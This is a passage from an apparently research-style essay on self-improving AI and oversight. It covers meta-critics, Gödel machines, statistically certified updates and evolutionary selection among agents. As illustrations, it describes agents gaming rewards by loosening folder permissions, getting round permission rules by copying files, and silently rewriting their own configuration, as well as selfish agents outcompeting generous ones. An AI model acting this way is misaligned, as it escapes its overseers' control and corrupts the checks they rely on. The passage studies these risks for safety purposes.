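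Claude's knowledge of existing mathematics does not count against closure, because Schaul lets an agent start with as much human knowledge as the designers like. Alpöge's guidance does count against it, as does the OpenAI result if it arrived while the work was under way. Both helped with coverage by showing Claude where to look, but Lean could check arguments without either. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a proof checker can supply reliable feedback at enormous scale. It is much weaker evidence that a closed loop can find its own direction, because nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof alone.

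### Language games and the meta-critic

Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty because it has proof checkers, and few other subjects have anything similar. For language in general, Schaul found in 2024 that no existing training method gave good enough feedback for a closed loop. Training a model to predict the next word ties it to real text, but that text is a poor guide to what would be useful and gives no direction beyond the existing data. Feedback from people during training is aligned with their preferences by definition, but it opens the system. A reward model trained to predict those preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can exploit the reward model's mistakes, especially once the agent's outputs no longer resemble the ones people judged.

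Schaul proposes replacing one universal critic with many narrow ones. A *language game*, a term borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is a set of rules by which one or more agents exchange text, with a score for each player at the end. The game can be a debate, a negotiation, or a contest in which one agent tries to trick another into breaking its rules. A reliable scoring rule is much easier to write for one such game than for everything an agent might say.

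*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) describes one such game. One player writes a solution to a problem, receives a critique that may be helpful or deliberately misleading, and decides whether to revise the solution. Repeated rounds of play improved the model's reasoning on a variety of tasks.

Something still has to decide which games the agent should play, and Schaul assigns this to a *meta-critic*. It only has to judge whether a game does more good than harm overall, not evaluate every sentence, and it can wait until the agent has played for a while. Suppose a game rewards a coding agent for passing builds, and the agent learns to loosen folder permissions. A meta-critic that noticed this could drop the game. Schaul thinks detecting bad behaviour afterwards may be much easier than designing games that prevent it.

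A simple model shows how much this can achieve. Let the score that game $i$ gives to some behaviour be

$$s_i=v+b+e_i,$$

where $v$ is the behaviour's real value, $b$ is an error that all the games share, and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to one game. If the separate errors are independent and typically about one point in size, averaging over 100 games reduces them to about a tenth of a point. The shared error $b$ stays exactly as it was. If every game gives credit for finished tasks and none gives credit for asking permission, no choice among the games will teach the agent to ask.

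The meta-critic needs some other knowledge of what people want to detect the shared error. But in a closed system the meta-critic is one more proxy, and nothing outside can correct it. The problem gets harder if agents invent their own games, as Schaul suggests they might. He concedes that this larger game has no well-defined feedback, and leaves open whether a substitute such as the agent's rate of learning would keep it aligned. Agents that can also rewrite their own code, as the Gödel machine would, could improve even further, but they have fewer fixed parts that a designer can rely on.

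### One agent or a community

Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years, and expects them to do better than one philosopher talking alone for as long. Different agents can set one another problems that none would have set itself. An agent that practises only against itself can also cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A population that contains all three kinds of player would expose the weakness of each strategy. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that self-play can produce skills that work only against a narrow range of opponents.

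The fullest case for this sort of variety comes from research on *open-endedness*, the capacity of a system to keep producing things that are new and worth learning from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a paper that Schaul co-wrote, define it from an observer's point of view. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting what the system will produce at time $T$, after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is *novel* if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

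$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if a longer history always helps, so that $\mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t<t'<T$. A television that shows random static soon fails the first test, because the observer works out that it is only static. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next.

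Agents that learn at the same time are a natural source of novelty, since the best strategy for each keeps changing as the others improve. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, which trains a population of agents in simulated terrains that change along with them. POET sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another, and its agents eventually solve terrains that agents trained on them directly cannot. But a population can run out of new problems if its world is too simple, and POET stops producing anything new once its agents can handle every terrain that its format allows.

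The evidence that a community is better than one agent is mixed. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go with the help of self-play. *SPELL* (2025) reports that training several specialised language models together is effective, but that the gains often level off after several rounds. It has one model play several roles instead. *Search Self-play* (2025) argues that under either arrangement, a model that both sets and solves problems can draw only on what it already knows, so its method lets the model retrieve outside documents.

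A community of copies of one model has the same knowledge gaps as a single copy. Variety helps most if the agents know different things or can test their ideas against something that does not depend on their opinions. Hughes and colleagues want the second. Their route to superhuman AI follows the scientific method, in which a system tests its hypotheses against a source of evidence, so their argument for open-endedness does not support sealing the system off.

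Critics worry about what else such a system might produce. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether designers can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, object that if novelty means an observer can always expect later outputs that are harder to predict, a safety check on current outputs may not hold for later ones. They cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

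Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment does not follow from novelty alone, since a system that produced surprising theorems forever might harm nobody. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety must trade off against one another, but they support this with examples, not a proof. They argue more convincingly that agent communities may not regulate themselves, because agents that coordinate well in a controlled setting may fail to do so elsewhere, or may coordinate on something harmful.

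Hughes and colleagues share many of these concerns and argue that people can guide an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand what it produces. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly understanding can fall behind. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein's draft guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not fully prove. Mathematicians could accept the result anyway because Lean had checked it. An overseer who cannot follow what a population of agents is doing to a company's computers has no such checker.

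### From capability to values

The data processing inequality prevents a closed system from gaining information about anything outside it. Schaul's argument is compatible with this in mathematics, because what the system contains already settles the answers. A program that can calculate pi determines the billionth digit before computing it. Similarly, Lean's rules and a formal statement determine whether a proof exists, and the agent needs only the time and ingenuity to find it. A fixed checker can therefore judge proofs about objects that nobody had thought of when the system started.

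Human values differ on this point, since the starting state may not determine how people would want agents to use a tool the agents have just invented. When the desired capability is good conduct, Schaul's first condition requires feedback that stays aligned with human values throughout. The argument then assumes a way of keeping a system aligned, which is what it was supposed to provide. Designers can meet the condition for theorem proving by installing Lean, but for values they would need a complete and correct standard of human approval, which nobody has. Schaul accordingly names gradual misalignment as one of the few limits on how far a closed loop can go.

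Part of the argument carries over. Designers can write some rules precisely, and a program can then enforce them indefinitely. It could, for instance, reject any change to a folder's permissions that lacks a recorded approval. But, as with the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the rule as written may not match what its designers meant. An agent could obey it to the letter by copying the protected files to a folder where it is free to edit them. Experts can vet a mathematical statement once and rely on it from then on, but designers of a rule for agents have to anticipate every way around it, including ways that depend on tools the agents have not yet invented.

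Greater capability makes this problem worse. Williams asks whether the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis extends much beyond mathematics and coding. If it does, agents will get better at finding their critics' mistakes in areas where no proof checker can stop them, and a critic that wrongly approves one bad action in 1,000 will offer less and less protection. Schaul writes that people who build superhuman AI "will almost surely want" to keep checking whether it is aligned, and will probably intervene during training. They could do so by changing which games the agents play, but then the system would no longer be closed.

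## The case for update rules that admit only proven or tested changes

Schaul's closed loop needs feedback that stays accurate about everything the agents do. A more modest proposal is to let agents suggest any change and put the safeguard in the update rule, the procedure that decides which changes become part of the system. If the rule admits only changes that meet a strict standard, people don't have to approve each one. The coding agent from the earlier example could still invent its trick of loosening folder permissions, but the trick would have to pass a proof check or a test before it entered the skill library.

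### Rewriting only on proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out the strictest rule of this kind. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that runs two programs. One deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, itself included. It looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

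$$u(\text{switch to the new code now})>u(\text{keep the present code}),$$

where $u$ is expected utility, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Once it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of better rewrites it might find later. If a rewrite brings a small gain now but blocks a larger one that the machine can expect later, the inequality is false and a sound system cannot prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its initial way of searching. The machine need not calculate either utility exactly. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it may only have to show that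 the time saved over its lifetime exceeds the time needed to install the change.

The designers write the axioms before the machine starts. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, how the environment might behave, and the utility function. They also include probability theory, so the machine can prove statements about expected reward without knowing what will happen.

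A Gödel machine ignores every improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber does not see this as a problem because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people adopt unproven changes all the time after trying them and seeing that they work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. They also find that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Undecidability does not rule out proving that particular changes are improvements, since software tools routinely prove useful facts about particular programs even though no tool can do so for all programs. A more specific difficulty arises when the new code will itself reason and approve further changes.

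### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose machine A acts only when a proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe. It considers building machine B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same $T$. To approve B, machine A wants to prove that everything B does will be safe. It knows that B acts only on proofs in $T$, so for every action $a$ it needs the step

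$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } a \text{ is safe, then } a \text{ is safe.}$$

Löb's theorem rules out this step, because $T$ can prove a sentence of the form "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is $0=1$, the sentence amounts to the claim that $T$ never proves $0=1$. If $T$ could prove that claim, then by the theorem it could also prove $0=1$. So A can verify B's actions only one at a time, by finding the proofs that B would find, and if A could do that in advance, it would have little reason to build B.

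None of this shows that B is unsafe, and many rewrites are unaffected. If a change speeds up a subroutine without altering its results, A would make much the same later decisions with or without the change, so it does not need to justify them. The obstacle applies to rewrites whose value depends on conclusions that the new reasoner has not yet reached. Schmidhuber argues that a proof justifying the first rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. That is true of any proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem makes such proofs hard to find.

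One workaround is to give A a stronger system, consisting of $T$ and an axiom that $T$ is reliable. A can then approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But each successor's system is weaker than its predecessor's, so a machine that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that $T$ and the previous axioms are reliable, runs out after 100 generations. Alternatively, the designers can forbid every successor to change $T$ or the program that checks its proofs. A then does not need to prove that $T$ is reliable, because the designers have taken responsibility for it, but the machine and its successors can never improve their own logic.

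In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They ask when an agent would not want to modify its later self. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, specifying what to do in every situation. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is valid, but it does not address whether an agent can trust its later self, because this agent leaves no decisions for later.

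An agent that decides one situation at a time can get stuck with a worse outcome than it could have had. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent expects to press red on the other turn, it will press red on this one too, even though it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and concede that the agent's trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

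They then consider a version in which the agent reasons about its later choices but must predict them perfectly. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that condition and finds that an error in predicting later choices carries over in full to the result. If the error does not shrink as the agent learns, the agent may keep seeing some advantage in modifying itself. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, Demski's more recent work uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The work models human progress and AI progress as two separate reasoners and examines when one should trust the other.

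This second question matters more for oversight, because an agent that trusts its successors will pass on its goals unchanged, including any mistakes in them.

### Tests and an error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replace proof with a statistical test. Their *Statistical Gödel Machine* runs the current system and a proposed replacement under matched conditions, such as the same random seeds, and records the difference in score for each pair of runs. It first removes unpromising candidates with a quick screening, then tests the rest for longer on separate runs. It adopts a candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

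The default test measures evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The machine starts with a stake of 1 and bets, pair by pair, that the candidate will do better. It adopts the candidate if the winnings reach a set level. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever grows to 33 is at most one in 33.

An error limit of 5% might be acceptable for a single test. But forty independent tests of useless changes, each with a 5% chance of error, would let at least one through about 87% of the time, and every adopted change becomes the starting point for the next. Wu and colleagues therefore set a budget $\delta$ for the chance of *ever* adopting a change that is no improvement, and divide it among all the tests. Test number $k$ gets

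$$\alpha_k=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The series $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so the allowances never total more than $\delta$, however long the system runs. With a budget of 0.05, the first test gets about 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. In the bet, this means the first candidate has to multiply the stake by about 33 and the tenth by about 3,300. Failed tests use up the budget too. If the first nine candidates fail, the tenth still has to meet the limit of 0.0003, even though the system has not yet adopted any updates.

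Hoeffding's inequality, which Wu and colleagues offer as an alternative test, makes the cost easy to calculate. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the candidate's average advantage over $n$ pairs is $\bar d$, the machine can adopt it when

$$n>\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{\bar d^{\,2}}.$$

| Test number | Error allowance | Pairs needed, average gain 0.10 | Pairs needed, average gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
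| 1 | 0.030 | 700 | 2,790 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 980 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1,620 | 6,480 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 2,540 | 10,160 |

A late improvement needs more evidence than an early one of the same size because its allowance for error is smaller. The shrinking allowance raises the amount of evidence needed only slowly, but shrinking gains raise it much faster. Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed, and a system that has already made its easy improvements will probably find smaller ones.

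A population also has to share one budget among its members. If 100 agents each have a separate budget of 0.05 and use all of it, the chance that at least one adopts a bad change could exceed 99%, and the others may then copy that change. Splitting a single budget equally gives each agent 0.0005 and allows 0.0003 for its first test, a limit that a lone agent reaches only at its tenth test. Even so, each test compares two versions of one agent while the others stay the same, so if several agents change at once, their certificates apply to combinations of agents that no longer exist.

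### What the tests caught and missed

Confirmation can catch serious mistakes. In an image-recognition experiment, screening with four short training runs suggested that a change in training would raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Twelve longer confirmation runs showed a loss of about four points, and the system rejected the change. In another experiment, the system could alter how finely a program divides an interval to compute an integral. When Wu and colleagues relied on screening alone, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy setting adopted a harmful change. They observed no errors when they also required confirmation.

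They also simulated 2,000 runs of forty rounds to compare the shared budget with separate limits of 5% per test. With separate limits, at least one useless or harmful change got through in about 4% of runs, far below the worst case, and nearly all of those changes had no effect. The shared budget cut the share of such runs to 0.15%. When the best available changes brought large gains of 0.25, the machine adopted only slightly fewer good changes under the shared budget, about 5.0 per run instead of 5.4. When the best gains were only 0.10, it adopted 0.32 per run instead of 1.30 and lost about three quarters of its total improvement.

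A better test could recover only part of this loss. Wu and colleagues calculate that if each confirmation may use at most 512 yes-or-no observations, even the best possible test would detect a gain of 0.10 only 62% of the time on the first attempt, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. (They used a slightly different schedule for this calculation.) They also prove that with such a cap on evidence, the total number of adopted changes is almost certainly finite. Their upper limit on the expected number contains the factor $2^{512}$, so it is too large to indicate when improvement would end. Still, a system meant to improve indefinitely will probably have to gather more evidence per test over time.

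The guarantee also depends on people applying the statistics correctly. Wu and colleagues first reported certified gains on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in a simulated moon landing. In their revised version, they no longer count the CIFAR-10 gains as certified, because the lower bounds are negative, and they say the moon-landing graph has the same problem. People had to find the fault in this safeguard, as they did with the bugs in Lean's kernel.

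### Limits on learning and on acceptance

A change can look like progress and still damage a system's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sorts numbers into two classes with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that seems useful. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten different points, even one made by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to ten examples would be no evidence that the agent could label an eleventh correctly.

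Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent can be sure of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all models it could reach under its update rule has a *capacity* below some limit. A common measure of capacity is the largest number of points that the models in a set can label in every possible way. Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately is not enough, because an agent free to switch among a million fixed models, each with a capacity of zero, may have a capacity as high as 19.

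The proposed *Two-Gate* rule accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the capacity of the reachable models under a cap that depends on the amount of training data. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, so an agent that exceeds the cap may still learn well in practice, as very large neural networks often do. Fresh test data would also expose an overfitted polynomial, whatever its degree. The cap adds assurance that the available data are enough to find a model nearly as good as the best reachable one. Both gates assume that the data come from one unchanging source, which is doubtful for a population that keeps inventing new tasks and tools.

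In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) studies a limit on what an update rule can accept. The experiments use small programs built as trees of logic gates. With four inputs, two lower gates feed one root gate. A repair agent must make the program match a hidden target, and a checker either accepts its proposal or returns an input on which the proposal fails. One search method tries candidates in a fixed order, while the other records the failures and skips any candidate that would repeat one.

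Lu compared blind search with search that used feedback in 36,864 paired runs. In runs with eight inputs and permission to edit every gate, blind search called the checker 1,094 times on average, and search with feedback called it about ten times. These counts leave out the work of filtering candidates, so the saving in computation is smaller than the difference in calls. Both methods solved the same 2,187 targets, so feedback reduced the number of checks needed but did not add to the tasks that the checker could accept.

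Some tasks stay out of reach for a reason that does not depend on the runs. Suppose the agent may change the lower gates to AND, OR or XOR, but the root must remain AND. The target is "(first and second) or (third and fourth)", which gives 1 for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0. All three kinds of gate turn two zeros into a zero, so the lower gate that receives the two zeros outputs 0, and so does the AND at the root. No search method can find an acceptable program until someone permits a change to the root. Lu proves more generally that a new system can get a formerly unreachable task accepted only if the checker now accepts something it used to reject, or the rules now admit material they used to exclude.

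These experiments involve no neural network, but the logic applies to any update rule with a fixed checker and fixed permissions. This is partly good for safety, because if the rules exclude every program that changes folder permissions, an agent cannot get one accepted by becoming better at searching. The limit holds only while the agents cannot alter the rules, and better performance is not evidence that anyone should relax it.

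### A valid certificate for a bad change

Suppose the Statistical Gödel Machine governs the coding agent, and each task scores 1 if the build passes and 0 if it fails. Loosening permissions raises the share of passing builds from 70% to 90%. With an average gain of 0.2, about 175 pairs of builds are enough for adoption on the first test. The certificate would be correct, since the new version does pass more builds, and testing it on 10,000 more would strengthen the evidence. The error budget limits the chance of being wrong about the score, but offers no protection if the score omits something that matters.

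The designers could add a safety test, for instance one requiring the agent to take unauthorised actions in fewer than one task in 10,000. Even if a candidate takes none, confirming that its rate is below this limit requires about 35,000 tasks at the first test's allowance and about 81,000 at the tenth's. Ruling out a rare harm can therefore take hundreds of times more evidence than confirming a useful gain. The test also needs a record of what the owners allow in order to detect unauthorised actions.

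An easier safety test would require only that each candidate not be much worse than the version it replaces. But if every update may raise the rate of unauthorised actions by 0.1 percentage points, fifty updates can raise it by five points without any of them failing the test. Comparing every candidate with the original system as a fixed baseline prevents this accumulation.

Tests of current behaviour may also miss how an update affects later versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues identify a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. The same could be true of safety, if an updated agent behaves well but produces successors that behave worse. Schmidhuber's rule would require a proof that accounts for all those successors, whereas a statistical test covers only the versions being tested.

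### Standards set at the start

The designers of a Gödel machine choose its utility function, and the machine may replace that function only if the replacement is better by the old one's standard. This keeps a good objective from drifting, but it also prevents a bad one from being corrected. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the machine earns three points whenever an external input sets two particular bits to 1. If a robot could make its own sensor send those bits, it might prove that it should spend its life doing so. Schmidhuber mentions a similar case, in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever and the machine deletes its proof searcher to save time.

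Test data raise the same problem. Wu and colleagues show that a machine can keep reusing a fixed pool of test items if it draws them at random after each candidate is final, but the certificate applies only to that pool. If the pool holds 1,000 problems, a candidate that had memorised the answers would earn a valid certificate without being better at anything else. New problems from outside would expose the memorisation, but then the system would be receiving fresh data.

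A standard fixed at the start may or may not count as outside oversight, depending on what the oversight is for. If the aim is to block changes, a test that the agents cannot alter counts, because they do not control its results. Sealed audits work this way, and Wu and colleagues also protect their verifier from the updates it checks. A Gödel machine has no such permanent part. It can rewrite even its proof searcher, so its safety depends entirely on the proofs it has already accepted and the axioms behind them.

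Fixing the standard at the start does not count as correcting it, because a fixed standard, like a frozen anchor, does not account for new situations. A well-designed update rule can spare people from approving each change if they can specify and measure what they want. Otherwise, the rule will still issue valid certificates for whatever it measures, which may not be what people want.

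## Whether selection among agents preserves alignment

An update rule controls which changes an agent adopts, but how common each kind of agent becomes depends on how fast it multiplies. Suppose generous agents give half of what they earn to humans and spend the rest on making copies of themselves, while selfish agents spend everything on copies. The ratio of selfish to generous agents doubles every round. If the selfish agents start as one in 1,000, they make up half of the population after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty. None of the generous agents has changed, so an auditor who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong.

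Selection can favor agents that do their task badly, even when no agent is trying to get ahead. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) put twenty copies of one language model into a market for arithmetic. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a short piece of text) cost the agent one unit. At the start, agents wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts then replaced those of the bankrupt agents. After 25 rounds, agents wrote about 160 tokens per answer, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. In a second market, which fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens,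 accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

Nobody had told the agents how the market paid, and they had no memory or feedback. Accuracy fell because working through a sum takes tokens, so a charge on tokens also selected against careful work. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, the whole final population descended from one founding agent. Pilgrim and colleagues built the copying and the bankruptcies into the experiment, so it is good evidence of what selection does under those conditions, but not of how often they occur in real markets.

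Some argue that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, do not find this wider argument compelling as it stands, and point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Much depends on whether people decide which agents multiply. If they do, they can favour good conduct, as dog breeders favour gentle dogs. If agents instead multiply by winning resources from one another, nobody selects for good conduct, so it has to give agents some other advantage to persist.

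### Farms that refuse to trade

Chassang's farming game removes all human control after the start. Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. In every round, it plants a seed and meets a randomly chosen farm that grows the other crop. If both agree to trade, they make beer, and each farm divides its share between giving it to humans to drink and investing it in its own expansion. Some farms close at the end of the round, and the farms that invested the most beer have the best chance of taking over the vacant places. A new farm inherits its owner's constitution, a short list of written principles that the agent consults when making decisions.

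Humans give the farms nothing in return for beer, so generosity only slows a group down. This makes the problem harder than the similar one in human societies, where punishing free-riders can help a whole group prosper. But no farm can make beer alone, so other farms hold a selfish one back when they refuse to trade with it.

Chassang compared three starting constitutions. An *altruist* returns at least half of its beer to humans and trades with anyone. An *enforcer* returns as much but rejects partners who do not commit to returning at least 40%. A *norm enforcer* also rejects partners who are not selective themselves, or who do not require their own partners to be equally selective.

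OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions in the simulation, which had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for each constitution. In every round, 40 farms changed hands. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots for principles from scratch, using only the events of the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole constitution. The constitution was an agent's only memory, so notes on which seeds grew well competed for space with promises to humans.

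| Starting constitution | Humans' share of the beer | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Refusing to trade raised the humans' share of the beer but reduced the total produced. Norm enforcers made 23% less beer than altruists because almost a quarter of their trades fell through. Humans therefore got only slightly more beer from norm enforcers than from plain enforcers, and chance could easily account for the difference. If every farm had traded freely and kept its promise to give half, humans would have received about 8,500 units.

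None of the three constitutions lasted. Over the final twenty rounds, the farms sent only about 6% of their beer to humans, whichever constitution they had started with. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, but the commitments had gradually weakened, become conditional, or given way to advice about seeds and growth. Farms were still turning down trading partners at the end, even though they sent little of their beer to humans.

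### One selfish farm and many

Plain enforcement can unravel. If one enforcer stops checking its partners but keeps sharing, the others still trade with it because they check only whether a partner shares. It therefore grows at least as fast as they do and can spread. Once enough farms have stopped checking, a farm that also stops sharing can find partners and outgrow everyone. Adding a rule to trade only with farms that check leaves a similar weakness, because a farm can drop the new rule without losing any partners. The norm enforcer's rule requires partners to follow that same rule in full, so a farm that drops any part of it loses its trade with all the others.

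The arithmetic is simple if farms are either norm enforcers or selfish. Let $s$ be the share of beer that an enforcer gives to humans and $u$ the fraction of farms that are selfish. Enforcers trade only with enforcers, and selfish farms are left to trade with one another, so their growth rates are

$$(1-s)(1-u)\quad\text{for an enforcer and}\quad u\quad\text{for a selfish farm.}$$

With $s=0.5$ and one selfish farm in 100, the enforcers grow at about 0.5 and the selfish farm at 0.01, so it soon disappears. The rates are equal when a third of the farms are selfish. Above that point the selfish farms take over, and enforcers could then spread again only if they made up more than two thirds of the population.

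Chassang then asks what happens if mutations never stop. In this calculation one farm changes hands at a time, and mutations in either direction are equally likely but so rare that one kind of farm has taken over before the next mutation arrives. With $N$ farms, the fraction of time that the population consists of enforcers is

$$\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}.$$

For ten farms and $s=0.5$, a lone selfish farm takes over a population of enforcers about once in 38 attempts, while a lone enforcer takes over a selfish population once in 19,683. Being in the majority helps both kinds equally, so it doesn't affect the ratio of the two chances. The ratio comes from the enforcers' gift to humans, which halves their odds at each of the nine steps between one selfish farm and ten. Selfish takeovers are therefore $2^9=512$ times as likely as enforcer takeovers, and the population consists of enforcers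 1/513 of the time, or about 0.2%.

With 100 farms, the formula predicts that enforcers will be in control practically none of the time in the long run, but it does not show how soon they lose control. A lone selfish farm would succeed only about once in 270 quadrillion attempts, so rare, single mutations cannot explain why norm enforcement collapsed within 100 rounds of the simulation. A better explanation is that mutations were frequent there, with about 25 rewrites in every round, which could let weakened constitutions build up until they passed the tipping point. Chassang chose these high rates to speed up the evolution and save money, so a real population might decline much more slowly. However, as Chassang notes, the formula's equal mutation rates probably favor the enforcers, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover one that has been lost.

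### Enforcers that adapt to their numbers

Norm enforcers do worst when they are few, because they give away beer and turn down most of their possible partners. Chassang's remedy is the *pragmatic norm enforcer*, which shares and excludes others only when its own kind is numerous. In one version, pragmatic enforcers trade with everyone and keep all their beer while they are less than half of the population. Above half, they trade only with one another. They start sharing at 85% and give away half their beer at 95%.

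While outnumbered, pragmatic enforcers grow exactly as fast as selfish farms, so their share of the population no longer shrinks. Once numerous, they can share their beer and still grow faster. When they make up 95% of the population, an enforcer finds a partner 95% of the time and keeps half of the beer, so it grows at about 0.48, compared with 0.05 for a selfish farm. Chassang proves that under rare mutations such a population spends at least half of its time with pragmatic enforcers in complete control, as long as they do not start sharing too early. The drawback for humans is that they get nothing from these farms whenever the enforcers fall below 85%.

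The constitution Chassang tried in the simulation was milder. Farms following it gave 50% if their trading partner had committed to sharing and 30% if not. They relaxed their demands on partners if the average gift in the previous round was below 40%. Humans received 33.0% of the beer, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than from either of the other enforcers. Their share still declined over time but stayed above the share from either of the other enforcers throughout.

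The advantage remained when Chassang repeated the runs with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans 34% of the beer, and norm enforcers gave them 27%. Pragmatic enforcement also did best in two single runs with gpt-5-mini. In one of those, plain enforcers did better than norm enforcers, so the benefit of enforcing the norm itself is less certain.

Only the pragmatic farms received a report of the average gift in the previous round, so some of their success may come from that information rather than from their principles. Someone also has to measure the average and report it truthfully. An agent that could falsify the figure could make the enforcers drop most of their restrictions.

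### Whether agents can read one another

To trade only with well-behaved partners, agents must know who behaves well. In the game, agents can see the principles their partners follow, and no farm can advertise one constitution while obeying another. Chassang names this as the most important of the model's strong assumptions. Anthropic, for example, publishes many details of Claude's constitution, but outsiders would find it hard to check that Claude applies it in every important decision.

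Norm enforcers can make occasional mistakes and still keep a lone selfish farm from spreading. Suppose enforcers that give away half of their beer wrongly reject one in ten fellow enforcers and wrongly accept one in ten selfish farms. Two enforcers then accept each other 81% of the time and grow at about 0.41, while a lone selfish farm is accepted by one enforcer in ten and grows at 0.10. The mistakes do lower the tipping point from 33% selfish farms to about 24%. A lone selfish farm can outgrow the enforcers only if they misjudge more than 27% of their partners.

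Small deviations are more dangerous. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which humans own the firms and machines make both consumer goods and new machines. If buyers can see exactly how a machine is programmed, machines that favour their own reproduction sell for less and die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of its programming, however accurate, the only stable outcome is an economy that makes nothing for humans.

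As a deviation shrinks, the penalty for it shrinks much faster than the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine diverting a fraction $d$ of its output into copying itself gains $d$ in growth and loses $5d^2$ because buyers sometimes notice. If it diverts half, it gains 0.5 and loses 1.25, so it dies out. If it diverts a tenth, it gains 0.1 and loses 0.05, so it spreads, and the next small diversion starts from that level. The farms in Chassang's mathematical model cannot cheat this way, since each type either shares or does not, but the farms in the simulation could. An enforcer accepts any partner that commits to 40%, so a farm could cut its gift from 50% to 40% without losing any trades.

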